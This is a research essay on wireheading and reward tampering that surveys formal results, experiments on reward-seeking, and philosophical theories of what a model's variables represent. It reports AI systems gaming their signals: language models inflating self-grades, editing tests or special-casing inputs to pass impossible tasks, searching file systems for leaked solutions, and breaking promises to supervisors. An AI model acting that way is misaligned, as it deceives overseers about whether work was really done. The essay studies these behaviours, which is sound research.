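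Restricting the agent to a short list of policies doesn't reliably help. An earlier theorem shows that, for such a list, there is nearly always a useful but imperfect reward function that doesn't reverse the ranking of any two policies. The paper shows by counterexample that the same conditions don't guarantee this for world models. It then proposes a relaxed definition of exploitation and gives a planning horizon short enough to avoid exploitation under that definition.

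The main theorem shows only that some pair of policies is ranked in the wrong order. These could be two bad policies that the agent would never choose, or the difference between them could be tiny. *Dream-MPC* (2026), which also searches for actions inside a learned model, found only small gaps between predicted and actual returns when the agent had to swing a jointed arm upright. The paper attributes this to its short planning horizon and to replanning after every step, both of which limit how far a plan can build on a mistake. An agent that has to guard a diamond for years can replan often, but it also needs a long horizon.

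An agent deceived by its model will often correct its mistake, which makes it different from an agent that values its percepts. If the guard later touches the hologram and its hand goes through, it will conclude that the diamond is gone and act accordingly, while a guard that values the picture would not care. This advantage depends on the guard checking, which it may have no reason to do.

### When the model is part of the world

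Better data can correct a mistaken label or an inaccurate simulation, but some errors are harder to remove because the agent is part of the world it models. An embedded agent, in the sense of Demski and Garrabrant, is smaller than its environment, so it can't store an accurate and detailed model of everything. Even if it knew the true laws of physics, it might be able to work out their consequences only roughly. Bayesian learning requires an agent to choose among complete hypotheses about the world, and an embedded agent may be unable to hold even one.

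An embedded agent's model can also change what it describes. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of mapping an unfinished road whose builders will see the map and build the road so that the map is wrong. Suppose thieves can read the guard's predictions and come exactly when it gives theft a probability below one half. Any probability below one half is then too low, because the thieves will come, and any other probability is too high, because they won't.

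This breaks the assumption in Claims 8 and 9 that the model is private. Oddly, a guard that values the diamond itself then has a reason to replace its accurate model with a false one, because it can see that the diamond would be safest if the guard always expected a theft. Like the guard that covers its screen to avoid threats, it would do this for the diamond and not for its percepts, but it would give up true beliefs as well as information.

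*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) examines what happens when AIXI treats its own actions as part of the world. Ordinary AIXI predicts how the environment will respond to its actions, but not the actions themselves. The paper's variant, joint AIXI, models the whole history of actions and percepts as the output of a single unknown program.

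Joint AIXI can fail to learn a very simple environment in which the agent outputs 0 or 1 at each step and the environment sends the same digit back. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's distribution assigns to the percepts the agent receives falls toward zero as the history grows. Under ordinary AIXI's distribution, that probability never drops below some fixed positive number.

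The failure depends on probability being lost to programs that stop producing output. If the agent rescales its predictions at each step so that they add up to 1, it learns to predict every deterministic environment, whatever actions it takes. Nobody knows whether this extends to environments with chance events. The action sequences that cause the failure are also uncomputable, and joint AIXI might never choose them. The theorem therefore shows that the usual guarantee of learning fails, but it doesn't show that the agent would behave badly in practice.

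Joint AIXI also treats each of its actions as evidence about what kind of world it lives in, because its actions are part of the history it tries to explain. This peculiarity matters more for the vault than the previous one. Suppose the guard thinks it is equally likely to be in a safe or a dangerous neighbourhood, and that guards like itself tape the lens 90% of the time in safe neighbourhoods and 10% of the time in dangerous ones. The table gives the probability that the diamond stays.

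| Action | Safe neighbourhood | Dangerous neighbourhood | Average if the action is not evidence | Average if the action is evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.8 | 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.65 = 0.68 |
| Tape | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 |

Guarding the diamond is better than taping the lens in both neighbourhoods, but a guard that treats its action as evidence tapes the lens, because doing so would be evidence that it lives in the better neighbourhood. This mistake comes from how the guard uses its model to compare actions, and it can occur even if the model is accurate and the utility function is about the diamond.

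*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* defends such reasoning as rational for an agent that has to deal with others like itself. If two copies of an agent play a prisoner's dilemma, each can take its own decision to cooperate as evidence that the other will cooperate, and both do better than if they had ignored the connection. The guard's case gives this reasoning less support, because taping the lens does not make the neighbourhood safe.

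The same paper proves that an embedded agent's predictions converge to the truth if its hypotheses include the universe it lives in, including the agent itself. The paper constructs such an agent using reflective oracles, which are imaginary devices that let programs answer questions about other programs of their own kind and that give random answers where a definite one would lead to a paradox. Wyeth and Hutter also consider reflective oracles an excellent approach, but they say its main limitation is that the agent still needs unlimited computation. The agent can include the true universe among its hypotheses only because it doesn't have to be smaller than that universe.

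## Do trained systems pursue signals or states?

The agents in the formal results maximize a utility function because their designers define them that way. Nobody writes a utility function into a neural network that learns from reward. The training algorithm uses reward to adjust the network's weights, and after training there may be no reward. The network need not represent reward, let alone choose its actions by how much reward they would bring, so Ring and Orseau's argument that a reward-seeker uses the delusion box doesn't automatically apply to it.

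AIXI would tape the lens in the vault as soon as its model predicted a higher reward for doing so, even if it had never touched the tape. Policy-gradient methods, a common way to train networks, work on actions the system has actually taken. After an action a in situation h, they change the weights θ by

Δθ = α · (r − b) · ∇ log π(a | h)

where r is the reward, b is the average reward so far and α is a small step size. The last factor is the change in the weights that makes a more likely. Suppose taping earns 1 and guarding earns 0.8 on average, and the system tapes with probability p. If a single weight sets the log-odds of taping, the average push toward taping is proportional to 0.2 · p(1 − p). That is 0.05 when p is 0.5, about 0.0002 when p is 0.001, and zero when p is zero. A system that never tries the tape gets no direct push toward it, although what it learns elsewhere may still generalize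 to the tape.

### Does training on reward produce a desire for reward?

Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward, and argues that reinforcement learning won't usually produce one. In one example, a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting trash in a can. At those moments the robot's network is mostly processing trash and cans, so the reward updates strengthen whatever made it recognize and grab the trash. Later the robot may work out that the button causes the updates. Pressing it would make the robot more inclined to press buttons and less inclined to pick up trash, which is bad by the robot's current goals. Dewey's agent leaves the reward computer alone for much the same reason, except that the robot got its goals from training rather than from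 a designer.

Turner argues that training selects for everything that goes along with reward as strongly as it selects for getting reward, so it need not favour systems that want reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, the agent might come to seek the goal or to seek red things. Turner also sets aside the theorems that guarantee convergence to a reward-maximizing policy, because they assume the agent tries every action, and a real agent that did so even once would soon destroy itself. Turner grants that AIXI would wirehead, but notes that it is a reward maximizer by construction.

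The argument is weakest for language models. Turner accepts that if someone eats pizza while thinking how rewarding it will be, the reward strengthens that thought too. A robot that learns from scratch has no such thoughts at first, but a language model is trained on text about reinforcement learning before it receives any reward. The essay did not analyse this case, and a later note restricts the essay's argument to policy-gradient methods that don't use a world model. Turner has since come to think this prior knowledge makes reward-seeking more likely, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a reward optimizer. Others never accepted the essay's conclusion. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern argued that reward *is* the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

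Demski agrees with Turner that seeking reward is not part of the definition of a reinforcement learner, but thinks wireheading is a problem for a reason close to Cohen's. He argues that an accurate model of the process that issues the rewards will always predict them at least as well as an equally competent model of diamonds. The trainer therefore cannot use rewards or penalties to select specifically against a system that cares about that process.

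Turner answers that reinforcement learning strengthens tendencies to act rather than choosing among hypotheses about the source of reward. He adds that if a system comes to care about diamonds before it knows anything about its training, there may be almost no reward-directed thinking for later updates to strengthen. Demski doubts, with low confidence, that this order matters much, because a given example may change a large network in nearly the same way throughout training.

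Turner's and Demski's positions are more compatible than their exchange suggests. Turner argues that training on reward need not produce a system that seeks reward, and Demski argues that it can't rule out producing one. If both are right, we can't infer what a system pursues from its reward function. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the target states a system acts to bring about from the success metrics that shape it. Once training stops, only the target states still guide what the system does.

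In some experiments, a system can satisfy the signal without doing the task. A system that does so has exploited a loophole, but it may just be repeating behavior that was rewarded before. To show that the signal is its *goal*, one would have to show that the system changes its methods when it comes to believe that something else now produces the signal.

### Agents that can set their own reward

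Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, built a very simple delusion box. Two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, classified film reviews, did single-digit arithmetic or summarized news stories in a sentence, then graded their own answers from 0 to 1. In one condition, the model's grade was its reward. In another, the model still graded itself, but its reward was an external score for the answer. A control group received the external score as its reward and gave no grades.

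An ideal reward maximizer would always give itself full marks. If honest work earns at most 0.7 per step, for example, one honest step loses at least 0.3 in reward, which later steps can't recover because none can earn more than 1. The trained models also inflated their grades. On summaries, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05, compared with an accuracy of 0.20 in the control group. Grades for summaries exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they set the reward, but by 0.55 even when they had no effect on it, so more than half of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence. Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic too, but still got 75% of the answers right.

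This looks like a learned habit. The algorithm updated each answer together with its grade, so a poor summary followed by a 1 became more likely as a pair. The reward also didn't depend on the summary, so the low accuracy isn't a sign that Llama gave up the task for reward. Africa and Ting didn't test whether the models would look for another source of reward if high grades were no longer rewarded.

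Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, asked whether tampering is still a problem if it can earn only a small, fixed amount. The agents lived in a grid where they had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, which earned up to 1. They also had three "needs" that grew over time, and they could relieve them by seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. Each need started at 0.5, and the agent's drive D was the sum of their squares, so it started at 0.75. At every step the agent received the drop in D as extra reward. Over an episode of T steps, the intermediate values cancel:

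(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (Dₜ₋₁ − Dₜ) = D₀ − Dₜ ≤ 0.75, with t = T

Some agents had an additional action that reset all three needs to zero. By the sum above, resetting alone can earn at most 0.75. Metoyer checked 200 layouts and found that an agent could always earn at least 1.46 by resetting once or twice and reaching the goal. An ideal reward maximizer would therefore tamper a little and still solve the task.

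The trained agents did much worse. They learned to solve the task in 2 of 80 runs with the reset available, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, they succeeded in 0 of 20 runs with the reset and 20 of 20 without it. Their behaviour doesn't fit an addiction to the reset. Some agents pressed it far more often than chance early in training, but by the end their choices were close to random. In two of the four settings, they then pressed reset on about 6% and 10% of steps, less than the 14% expected from choosing among the seven actions at random.

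Metoyer's untested explanation is that an agent acting almost at random already presses reset often enough to keep its needs low. It then collects most of the 0.75 without learning anything, and these frequent small rewards drown out the rare one for reaching the goal. When Metoyer replayed the trained agents, they collected 93% to 96% of the maximum reward from their needs, but less than half the total reward of the best solutions.

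So the experiment shows neither a goal of getting reward nor much of a habit of tampering. If getting reward had been their goal, the agents would have solved the task, because solving it gave more reward. The agents failed to learn, which the incentive analysis of Everitt and colleagues would not have predicted, because it describes what a successful optimizer would do. The failure was also easy to fix. Under one standard setting, a penalty of 0.1 per reset brought the number of successful runs from 1 in 20 back to 20 in 20, although seven of those agents still reset at least once per episode. A penalty of 0.01 raised it only to 3 in 20.

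### Does the agent know the state at all?

An agent can have a goal of Hibbard's kind only if it represents the state that the goal is about. In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) tested whether agents that earn reward have learned such a representation. In each task, the agent and a random process add symbols to a string, and every symbol moves a hidden machine from one state to another. The agent sees the symbols but not the machine's state. It gets a reward of 1 if the machine ends in an accepting state and 0 otherwise.

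In the simplest task, the agent wins if the string contains an even number of 1s. Half the time, the agent chooses the last symbol and can guarantee a win if it has kept count. The rest of the time, it wins with probability 0.5. The best success rate is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Random play succeeds at a rate of 0.5, two thirds of that maximum, so an agent can look moderately successful without having learned anything.

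Allchin therefore also used a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the machine's state from the network's internal activity. A score of 0 means the probe does no better than always guessing the most common state, and 1 is perfect. Allchin counted an average score below 0.5 as a failure. The same kind of network could track the state perfectly when it received the correct state as a training signal, so lack of capacity doesn't explain the failures.

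The main test used 153 randomly generated machines. In 103 of them, no symbol sends two different states to the same state, so the agent can't forget any part of the history without risking an error. The probe failed on 86 of these, and on 20 of the other 50. Most agents on which the probe failed also earned little reward. On the 28 machines where agents earned at least 85% of the best possible reward, the probe recovered the state in 26. High reward was therefore good evidence that the agent had learned the state, though not proof.

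A network can also represent the state without using it. For the task of making a string end in 101, Allchin edited the network's activity so that the probe would read a different state. Across five training runs, these edits changed the agent's action in the expected way in 4% to 47% of cases, compared with 4% to 7% for random edits of the same size. In some runs, then, the probe could read the state from the network's activity, but the state may not have influenced the agent's actions.

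Allchin's experiment can show that an agent lacks something a state-directed goal requires, but not that the agent has such a goal. Also, the symbols the agent has seen fully determine the hidden state in these tasks, so the tasks test memory rather than judgement about things the agent can't see, such as a diamond when tape covers the camera lens.

### Language models that satisfy the tests

Developers now train language models on programming tasks in which automatic tests decide the reward. The tests correspond to the camera, and working software corresponds to the diamond. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave frontier models 20 hard tasks from three large open-source projects, such as repairing a memory leak in Linux. The models had no network access, and Gui had removed all later versions of the code. Nearly every model searched for the published solution anyway, mostly on the hardest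 tasks. They searched the project's history, then the raw storage behind it, then the rest of the file system.

Gui calls this a shortcut that the models learned in training environments where the answer had leaked. The explanation is plausible, since the models kept trying similar commands where none could work, but Gui inferred it from their behaviour and did not observe the training. The published fix does repair the software, so a model that found it would have reached the intended state, though by a route that Gui counts as cheating. This behaviour is therefore not a clear case of preferring signals to states.

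Tests that no correct program can pass remove this ambiguity. ImpossibleBench, the benchmark behind *Truthgate* (2026), alters programming tasks so that no legitimate solution passes. *Truthgate* reports that frontier models often pass anyway by editing the tests, writing special cases for the tested inputs, or redefining what it means for two values to be equal. These models are certainly exploiting loopholes, but their motive is less certain. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), the instructions told the agent to follow the specification but also stated that the task "is accepted when all tests pass", and an agent might take the second part as the real request. The instructions in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) leave less room for that reading, because they forbid special cases and tell the agent to write ABORT, with an explanation,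 if it can't complete the task as specified.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, came closer to testing for a goal by changing what a model believed about its grader and checking whether its behaviour changed to match. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other's, these preferences were swapped. The documents described the preferences but never showed a model acting on them. Each copy was then given a programming task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish only by breaking that promise.

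The models were early and late versions from one training run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training. The table gives the share of cases in which they broke the promise.

| | Documents say the grader rewards finishing | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% |
| Late version | 87% | 9% |

The late version's behaviour depended on the grader's supposed preferences more strongly than the early version's did. A fixed habit of breaking promises would not produce this dependence, so it is good evidence that reinforcement learning had moved the model toward a goal of satisfying its grader. It doesn't show that the model was a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, because the model that broke its promise also finished the programming task and so never had to choose between reward and the task. Højmark and colleagues add that they can't tell from their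 method whether a model pursues the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification.

They also tested models that had learned to cheat by changing the test files when Redwood Research trained them on programming tasks. This time the models only had to choose between two equivalent coding styles. On average, the grader's supposed preference shifted the choice by 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and by 86 points in the version that had learned to cheat. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift grew only from 2 points to 15. Coding style has nothing to do with test files, so at least in the first model, learning to exploit one loophole had changed behavior beyond that loophole.

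There is also some evidence from inside a released model. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguishes environments that are easy to cheat from those that are not. When researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so the model was using that representation. Allchin's edits could not establish such use in every run.

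### Planning toward a goal in a learned model

Some current systems have an explicit goal, so there is no need to infer it from behaviour. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, describe a robot arm that receives one picture of the finished task, such as an object in its proper place. A fixed encoder turns camera pictures into lists of numbers, called features. A second network, trained on thousands of hours of robot recordings, predicts how the arm's actions will change those features. The planner searches for the next H actions that minimize

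‖ẑₜ₊ₕ − z_g‖₁, with h = H

where ẑ stands for the predicted features at the end of the plan, z_g for the features of the goal picture, and the bars for the sum of the absolute differences. No reward enters into the training, which only makes the predictions more accurate. With the largest model, the arm succeeded in 67% of attempts at grasping an object, 50% at lifting one and 27% at picking one up and placing it elsewhere.

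RoboJEPA's planner scores every plan against its current goal, using the predicted internal states of a learned model. Those states are features that depend only on the camera images, so two histories that end in the same images end in the same features, even if in one of them someone has put a photograph in front of each lens. Hibbard's proposal is similar, but its utility function can score those histories differently because it also takes the agent's past actions into account. RoboJEPA's goal is therefore an observation-based utility in compressed form, and a good enough planner would give the same score to moving the object and to holding up the right photographs. Zholus and colleagues report no such behavior, and their arm would have had to put photographs in front of two cameras, one of them on its own wrist.

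*Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) uses a similar planner but trains the encoder together with the predictor, so that the encoder keeps only what affects the next state. This could remove irrelevant details, but each description still comes from the current observation alone. To get a goal of Hibbard's kind, the designer would have to define it on a state that the model infers from the whole history of observations and robot actions.

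Searching through thousands of possible plans is slow. *LePlanner* (Bansal, Naphade and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of the search with a trained controller that makes each decision 3 to 49 times faster and succeeds in 92% to 100% of attempts on four simulated tasks. During training, the controller scores well if it reaches the goal state early and stays there. Closeness to the goal is therefore a training signal in LePlanner, whereas in RoboJEPA it was the rule for choosing actions. RoboJEPA's formula specifies its goal, but experiments are again needed to determine whether LePlanner's controller aims at the goal state or has only learned movements that usually lead there.

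## What makes a variable in the agent's model stand for something in the world?

In Hibbard's first example, the agent has a utility of 1 when its guess equals r, an environment variable that neither sensor shows. But the function the agent computes uses r′, the variable in its learned model that fits the specification, and Hibbard points out that r′ is not the same thing as r. The shared letter only helps the reader, since the model would behave the same whatever its variables were called. Hibbard writes that utility would ideally depend on the state of the actual environment, but that this is impossible.

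A sceptic can conclude that such a utility function isn't about the environment. On this view, the function just turns a description into a number, and it concerns diamonds or hidden switches only if an observer interprets it that way. The sceptic may add that a capable agent will then simply change the function's inputs, which is wireheading.

This last step doesn't follow. Suppose the guard in the vault could leave its post and overwrite the memory cell that holds its diamond variable with the value "present". If its model represents both the cell and the diamond, it predicts that doing this would change the cell and leave the diamond unguarded. Its utility function uses the predicted value of the diamond variable, so the guard leaves the cell alone, however an observer interprets the variable. The sceptic's argument does threaten our description of the agent. For example, a hologram can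 fool the guard only if the guard's variable stands for something the guard can be wrong about.

In philosophy, the content of an inner state is what the state is about. According to *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), theorists broadly agree that inner states must get their content from some natural relation to things in the world. They disagree about which relation. A good way to test a proposed relation is to apply it to a possible error. Suppose a thief replaces the diamond with a glass copy, and the guard's variable keeps the value "present". The relation should determine whether the variable is wrong about the diamond or right about the glass.

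### Whatever it goes along with

On the simplest account, a variable stands for whatever it reliably covaries with. By this test, Hibbard's r′ stands for r. The agent sets r′ to the value that the first sensor showed one step earlier, which was the value of s at that step. Since r copies s with a delay of one step, r′ and r agree.

However, r′ agrees even better with the sensor. Suppose an intruder occasionally reverses the first sensor's reading, and reverses the second sensor's reading two steps later so that the two remain consistent. On the step after the first reversal, r′ is wrong about r but still matches what the sensor showed, as it always does while the agent leaves its own delusion box off. If a variable stands for whatever it tracks best, then r′ stands for a past observation, and Hibbard's agent has something close to an observation-based utility function.

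The account also has trouble explaining error in general. The best-known form of this difficulty is Jerry Fodor's "disjunction problem", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* illustrates with an inner symbol that both dogs and blows to the head can trigger. The account must explain why the symbol means "dog" and not "dog or blow to the head". *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) gives a similar case, in which a horse in poor light triggers a network's dog detector. If everything that triggers a state is part of its content, the guard's variable means "diamond or glass copy", so the thief has not fooled the guard.

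Fodor's solution was that mistaken causes depend on correct ones, but not the other way round. The horse triggers the detector only because it looks like a dog. If dogs stopped triggering it, horses in poor light would stop too, whereas the detector could stop responding to horses and still respond to dogs. This gives the intuitive answer about the glass copy, which affects the guard only because it looks like a diamond.

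The same test gives the wrong answer about the camera. A diamond affects the guard's variable only through a picture, so diamonds would have no effect on it if diamond pictures had none. But if somebody pointed the camera at a wall, diamond pictures could still affect the variable even though diamonds could not. The diamond's effect therefore depends on the picture's and not the reverse, so by Fodor's test the variable stands for the picture.

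### What the designer meant

The makers and users of an artefact seem the obvious people to decide what counts as an error in it. In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, Dennett (1988) describes a drinks machine that enters a state, Q, when someone inserts a US quarter. Some worthless metal discs also put it into Q. Dennett argues that only the shared intention of its designers, owners and users makes the machine a quarter detector rather than a quarter-or-disc detector.

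Dennett then has the machine shipped to Panama, whose quarter-balboa coins were for years struck from the same metal stock as US quarters. The machine can't tell the two apart. If the local soft-drink franchise chose it for its ability to detect quarter-balboas, then accepting one is correct from the first day, and accepting a US quarter is a mistake. If the machine arrived by accident, its first acceptance of a quarter-balboa has no meaning, but later ones count as correct once someone has put the machine to use.

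By this standard, the glass copy fools the guard because the owner wanted the guard to watch over a diamond. If a theatre had bought the same guard to watch over a glass prop, the value "present" would be correct when the guard saw that same piece of glass, even though nothing inside the guard had changed.

The designer's intention affects Hibbard's agent only through the specification and the matching algorithm. Suppose the algorithm picks the variable for the picture, and the guard tapes the lens. If the designer's intention determines what a variable stands for, the guard now has a false belief about the diamond. But the guard may have another variable in its model that correctly gives the diamond a 50% chance of being there, and it has no use for that information. So it is more accurate to say that the guard has the wrong goal. The designer's intention determines what a variable *should*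 stand for, and to find faults, the designer has to compare that with what the variable does stand for.

Dennett's example also bears on the sceptical reading. He reports that Fodor dismissed a similar case, arguing that such machines have only "derived" intentionality, meaning that they are about things only because people use them that way, while human thoughts are about things in their own right. The sceptic makes the same claim about utility functions as Fodor does about machines. Dennett accepts the claim for machines but denies that people are any different. He thinks we interpret an inner state by what it is for in both cases, and that there is no deeper fact to discover. If he is right, the sceptic's problem is not peculiar to artificial agents. Even if Fodor is right, a designer loses little, because a guard whose variable is about the diamond only in a derived sense can still protect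 the diamond.

### What the variable is for

Fred Dretske looked for functions that don't depend on anyone's intentions. Feser (2010) explains Dretske's argument with a faulty doorbell that rings by itself. We still take the ring to mean that someone has pressed the button, because the doorbell's function is to signal that. People gave the doorbell this function, but Dretske suggested that biological needs can give functions to organisms. His example is a marine bacterium whose magnetic sense guides it away from oxygen-rich water, which harms it. A magnet held nearby can make the bacterium swim the wrong way, and its magnetic sense then seems to misrepresent where the safe water is.

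Ruth Millikan bases functions on history. Very roughly, hearts have the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts pumped blood, and that is why there are hearts today. Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* stresses that a device may be unable to perform its function, because the process that produces such devices sometimes operates under abnormal conditions. This makes error possible, since a heart that can't pump is still a heart, and a state that fails to track diamonds may likewise still have the function of tracking them.

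The philosopher David Papineau's *Teleosemantics* uses monkeys' alarm calls to explain what decides a signal's job. The monkeys run into trees when they hear one call, look up when they hear another, and look down when they hear a third. These responses are useful when there is a leopard, an eagle and a snake, respectively, so the calls mean leopard, eagle and snake, even when they are false alarms. A call's content depends more on what listeners do with it than on what made the caller give it.

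In the guard, the planner takes the place of the listeners. If the variable reads "present", the planner keeps the guard at its post, and if it reads "absent", the planner sends the guard after the thief. Staying is useful when the real diamond is in the vault, so the variable is in error if it reads "present" because of the glass copy. But this answer needs a standard of usefulness independent of the guard's utility function, because by that function staying is useful as long as the variable reads "present", whether or not the diamond is there.

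For monkeys the standard is survival, and for a guard it could be the owner's choice of which guards to keep. Suppose the owner opens the vault once a month and scraps any guard whose diamond is gone. The remaining guards were kept because they kept track of diamonds, so tracking diamonds is their variable's function. If the owner never opens the vault and only looks at the camera's picture, guards are kept because the picture looks good, and it is much harder to say that the variable is about anything other than the picture.

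An agent's inner states can also acquire functions through learning. In Stich's summary of Dretske's later theory, an inner state may happen to indicate some condition in the world. If conditioning gives that state control over a movement *because* it indicates the condition, then indicating the condition becomes the state's function.

Hibbard's agent doesn't quite fit either pattern. The agent has r′ because it searched for a short program that predicts its sensor readings. That search never compared r′ with r, and the mature utility function gets no feedback from r either. It gives the agent a utility of 1 for matching r′, whether or not r′ is correct. So one could argue that the only function of r′ is to predict readings.

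That conclusion is too quick, because a part can perform one function by means of another, as a heart supplies the body with oxygen by pumping blood. The second sensor shows v, which copies r with a delay of one step, so r′ predicts the sensor's next reading by carrying the value of r. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) makes much the same argument about language models. It treats training as a form of artificial selection and argues that a model learning to predict what comes next builds inner representations, for example of the positions on a game board, because they help it predict. If r′ is in the agent's model because it tracks r, then r′ misrepresents r when the intruder fakes both sensors, even though r′ led the agent to expect the second sensor's faked reading.

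*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) emphasizes that, on such theories, a state needs both the right history and the right kind of downstream use. Some of Allchin's networks represented a hidden state without appearing to use it, so they would fail the second condition.

Whether representation requires a history is also debatable. Philosophers have imagined a being that forms by chance with the same inner organization as a person. It has no evolved functions because it has no ancestors, so its states seem to be about nothing. Drawing on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, *The Concept of Representation in ML* argues that the states of such a system can come to represent things once it learns from feedback and develops stable patterns of success and failure. This account suits artificial agents, most of which have a training history but no evolutionary one. It also implies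 that a guard's variable may come to stand for something different after deployment if the owner starts correcting the guard for different things.

### What fits the description

Hibbard's specification suggests instead that r′ stands for whatever fits its description. *Putnam's Paradox* (Lewis 1984) defends this idea for new words added to a language already in use. When a detective says that Jack the Ripper did certain things, the name comes to refer to whoever did them. The fit doesn't have to be perfect, as long as nobody fits better. If two people fit about equally well, the name refers indeterminately to both.

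This account handles error well. If the guard's description of the diamond includes "the stone that the owner put in the vault", the real diamond still fits it best after the theft, and the guard is wrong about where the stone is. But the detective can use words like "murder" and "London" that already refer to something, whereas the agent has only its model, in which r′ copies s′, v′ copies r′, and s′ depends on the other two. Apart from the sensors, these variables describe only one another. They share only a pattern, or *structure*, with the environment.

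The mathematician Max Newman showed in 1928 how little a match in structure establishes. His paper *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* responded to Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the unperceived world. Two systems have the same structure if their members can be paired off so that related members of one always correspond to related members of the other. For example, a group of people has the same structure as a drawing with a dot for each person and a line between the dots of any two who are acquainted. Newman objected that any collection with the right number of members can be given any structure, because we can always define a relation that holds between the required members. If we know only that *some* relation gives the world a certain structure, we know only how many things there are.

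Hibbard's example shows how easy it is to find a match. The seven-step cycle of its three variables fits the seven days of the week:

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | true | false | true | true | true | false | false |
| r | false | true | false | true | true | true | false |
| v | false | false | true | false | true | true | true |

Each row obeys Hibbard's rules, so if each step takes a day, r′ matches "today is Tuesday, Thursday, Friday or Saturday" exactly as well as it matches r. A random flip would break this match, but for any finite run one can replace the days of the week with a list of dates. If structure is the only criterion, r′ could stand for "today's date is on the list".

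One might object that such a list is not a real feature of the world. Newman considered a similar defence of Russell's theory, that the relation has to be real and not just a list of the things it holds between. He replied that one can always construct a relation that is real but trivial. For example, once we have named some events with Latin letters and others with Greek ones, "named with letters of different alphabets" is a real relation between them. The defender would then have to say that the intended relation is the important one, but there is no basis for ranking relations by importance if we know only which things they hold between. Newman concluded that Russell's theory needed at least one relation that we know directly, such as causal proximity.

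### Why a wire is not just more theory

Hilary Putnam made a similar argument about a whole language. Suppose the guard's theory contains the sentence "the diamond is in the vault". Reinterpret "the diamond" as referring to a doorknob in Paris, and adjust the meaning of "in the vault" so that it is true of the doorknob exactly when the original was true of the diamond. The sentence keeps its truth value, and similar changes throughout the language can preserve the truth value of every other sentence. In *Models and Reality*, Putnam concludes that even the total use of a language, including every observation and every theoretical principle, doesn't fix a single intended interpretation. Lewis credits Newman with anticipating the argument, apart from some mathematical detail.

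The natural reply is that causes rule out the doorknob, because light from the diamond reaches the guard's camera and light from the doorknob doesn't. Putnam answers that a causal theory of reference is "just more theory". If we add the sentence "the variable stands for whatever causes its values" to everything else the guard believes, we can reinterpret "causes" along with the other words, so causality "becomes just another relation" (*The incoherence of metaphysical realism*, Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

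Lewis replies that this confuses a constraint with a statement of it. The constraint is that an interpretation must assign to each variable something that really stands in the causal relation to it, not that it must make the sentence about causes come true. For example, one can reinterpret the equation oₜ = s′ₜ in Hibbard's model like any other equation, but the camera's wire physically connects the guard to this vault even if the guard has no theory of wires. Lewis admits that a determined opponent can always demand to know what "causal" refers to, and so never loses the debate, but he thinks this reflects the rules of debate rather than anything about reference.

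Lewis himself preferred another constraint, that some things are more eligible to be referred to than others because their boundaries follow real divisions in nature. Silver things form a more eligible class than metal things, and both are far more eligible than an arbitrary collection. This counts against the list of dates and "diamond or glass copy". It helps less with the camera, because a picture is also an eligible thing to refer to. Hibbard's preference for short programs doesn't enforce this constraint, because it favours simple models, which can still have strange interpretations.

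*A Relational Response to Newman's Objection to Russell's Causal Theory of Perception* (2013) argues that Newman's objection extends to every causal theory of perception. If a perceiver knows objects only as the causes of its percepts, it is unclear how the perceiver could know more about them than their structure. This problem is serious for a theory of knowledge but less so for the designer of a guard, who needs the guard's variable to stand for the diamond but doesn't need the guard to know what makes it do so.

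### Are sensors and actions enough?

In Hibbard's first example, the links through the sensors rule out most of the unwanted interpretations. If r had a different value at one step and nothing else about that step changed, the second sensor would show a different value at the next step. Changing the calendar date would change neither sensor, so the dates are not part of the causal process, even if they match it perfectly.

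Several candidates remain because the same value is passed along a chain. It is first the value of s and the reading of the first sensor, then the value of r, then the value of v and the reading of the second sensor. Causation alone doesn't single out one link in this chain, but the specification does, because it describes the variable as the one that *neither sensor shows*. The causal connection and the description together identify r, although neither would alone. Lewis recommends mixed accounts of this kind for cases where causal theories fail.

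The agent's actions contribute less in this example than a guard's can, because they can't affect s, r or v. If the guard has only a single camera, its variable correlates with the picture at least as well as with the diamond. If the guard also weighs and scratches the stone, the diamond can affect the variable without going through the camera. A glass copy might still produce the right picture, but it would fail the scratch test, and the variable would change to "absent" while the picture stayed the same. These tests don't rule out the reading that the variable stands for a complicated pattern of pictures, weights and scratches, but Lewis's constraint counts against it, as does any history in which the owner retained the guards that kept diamonds safe.

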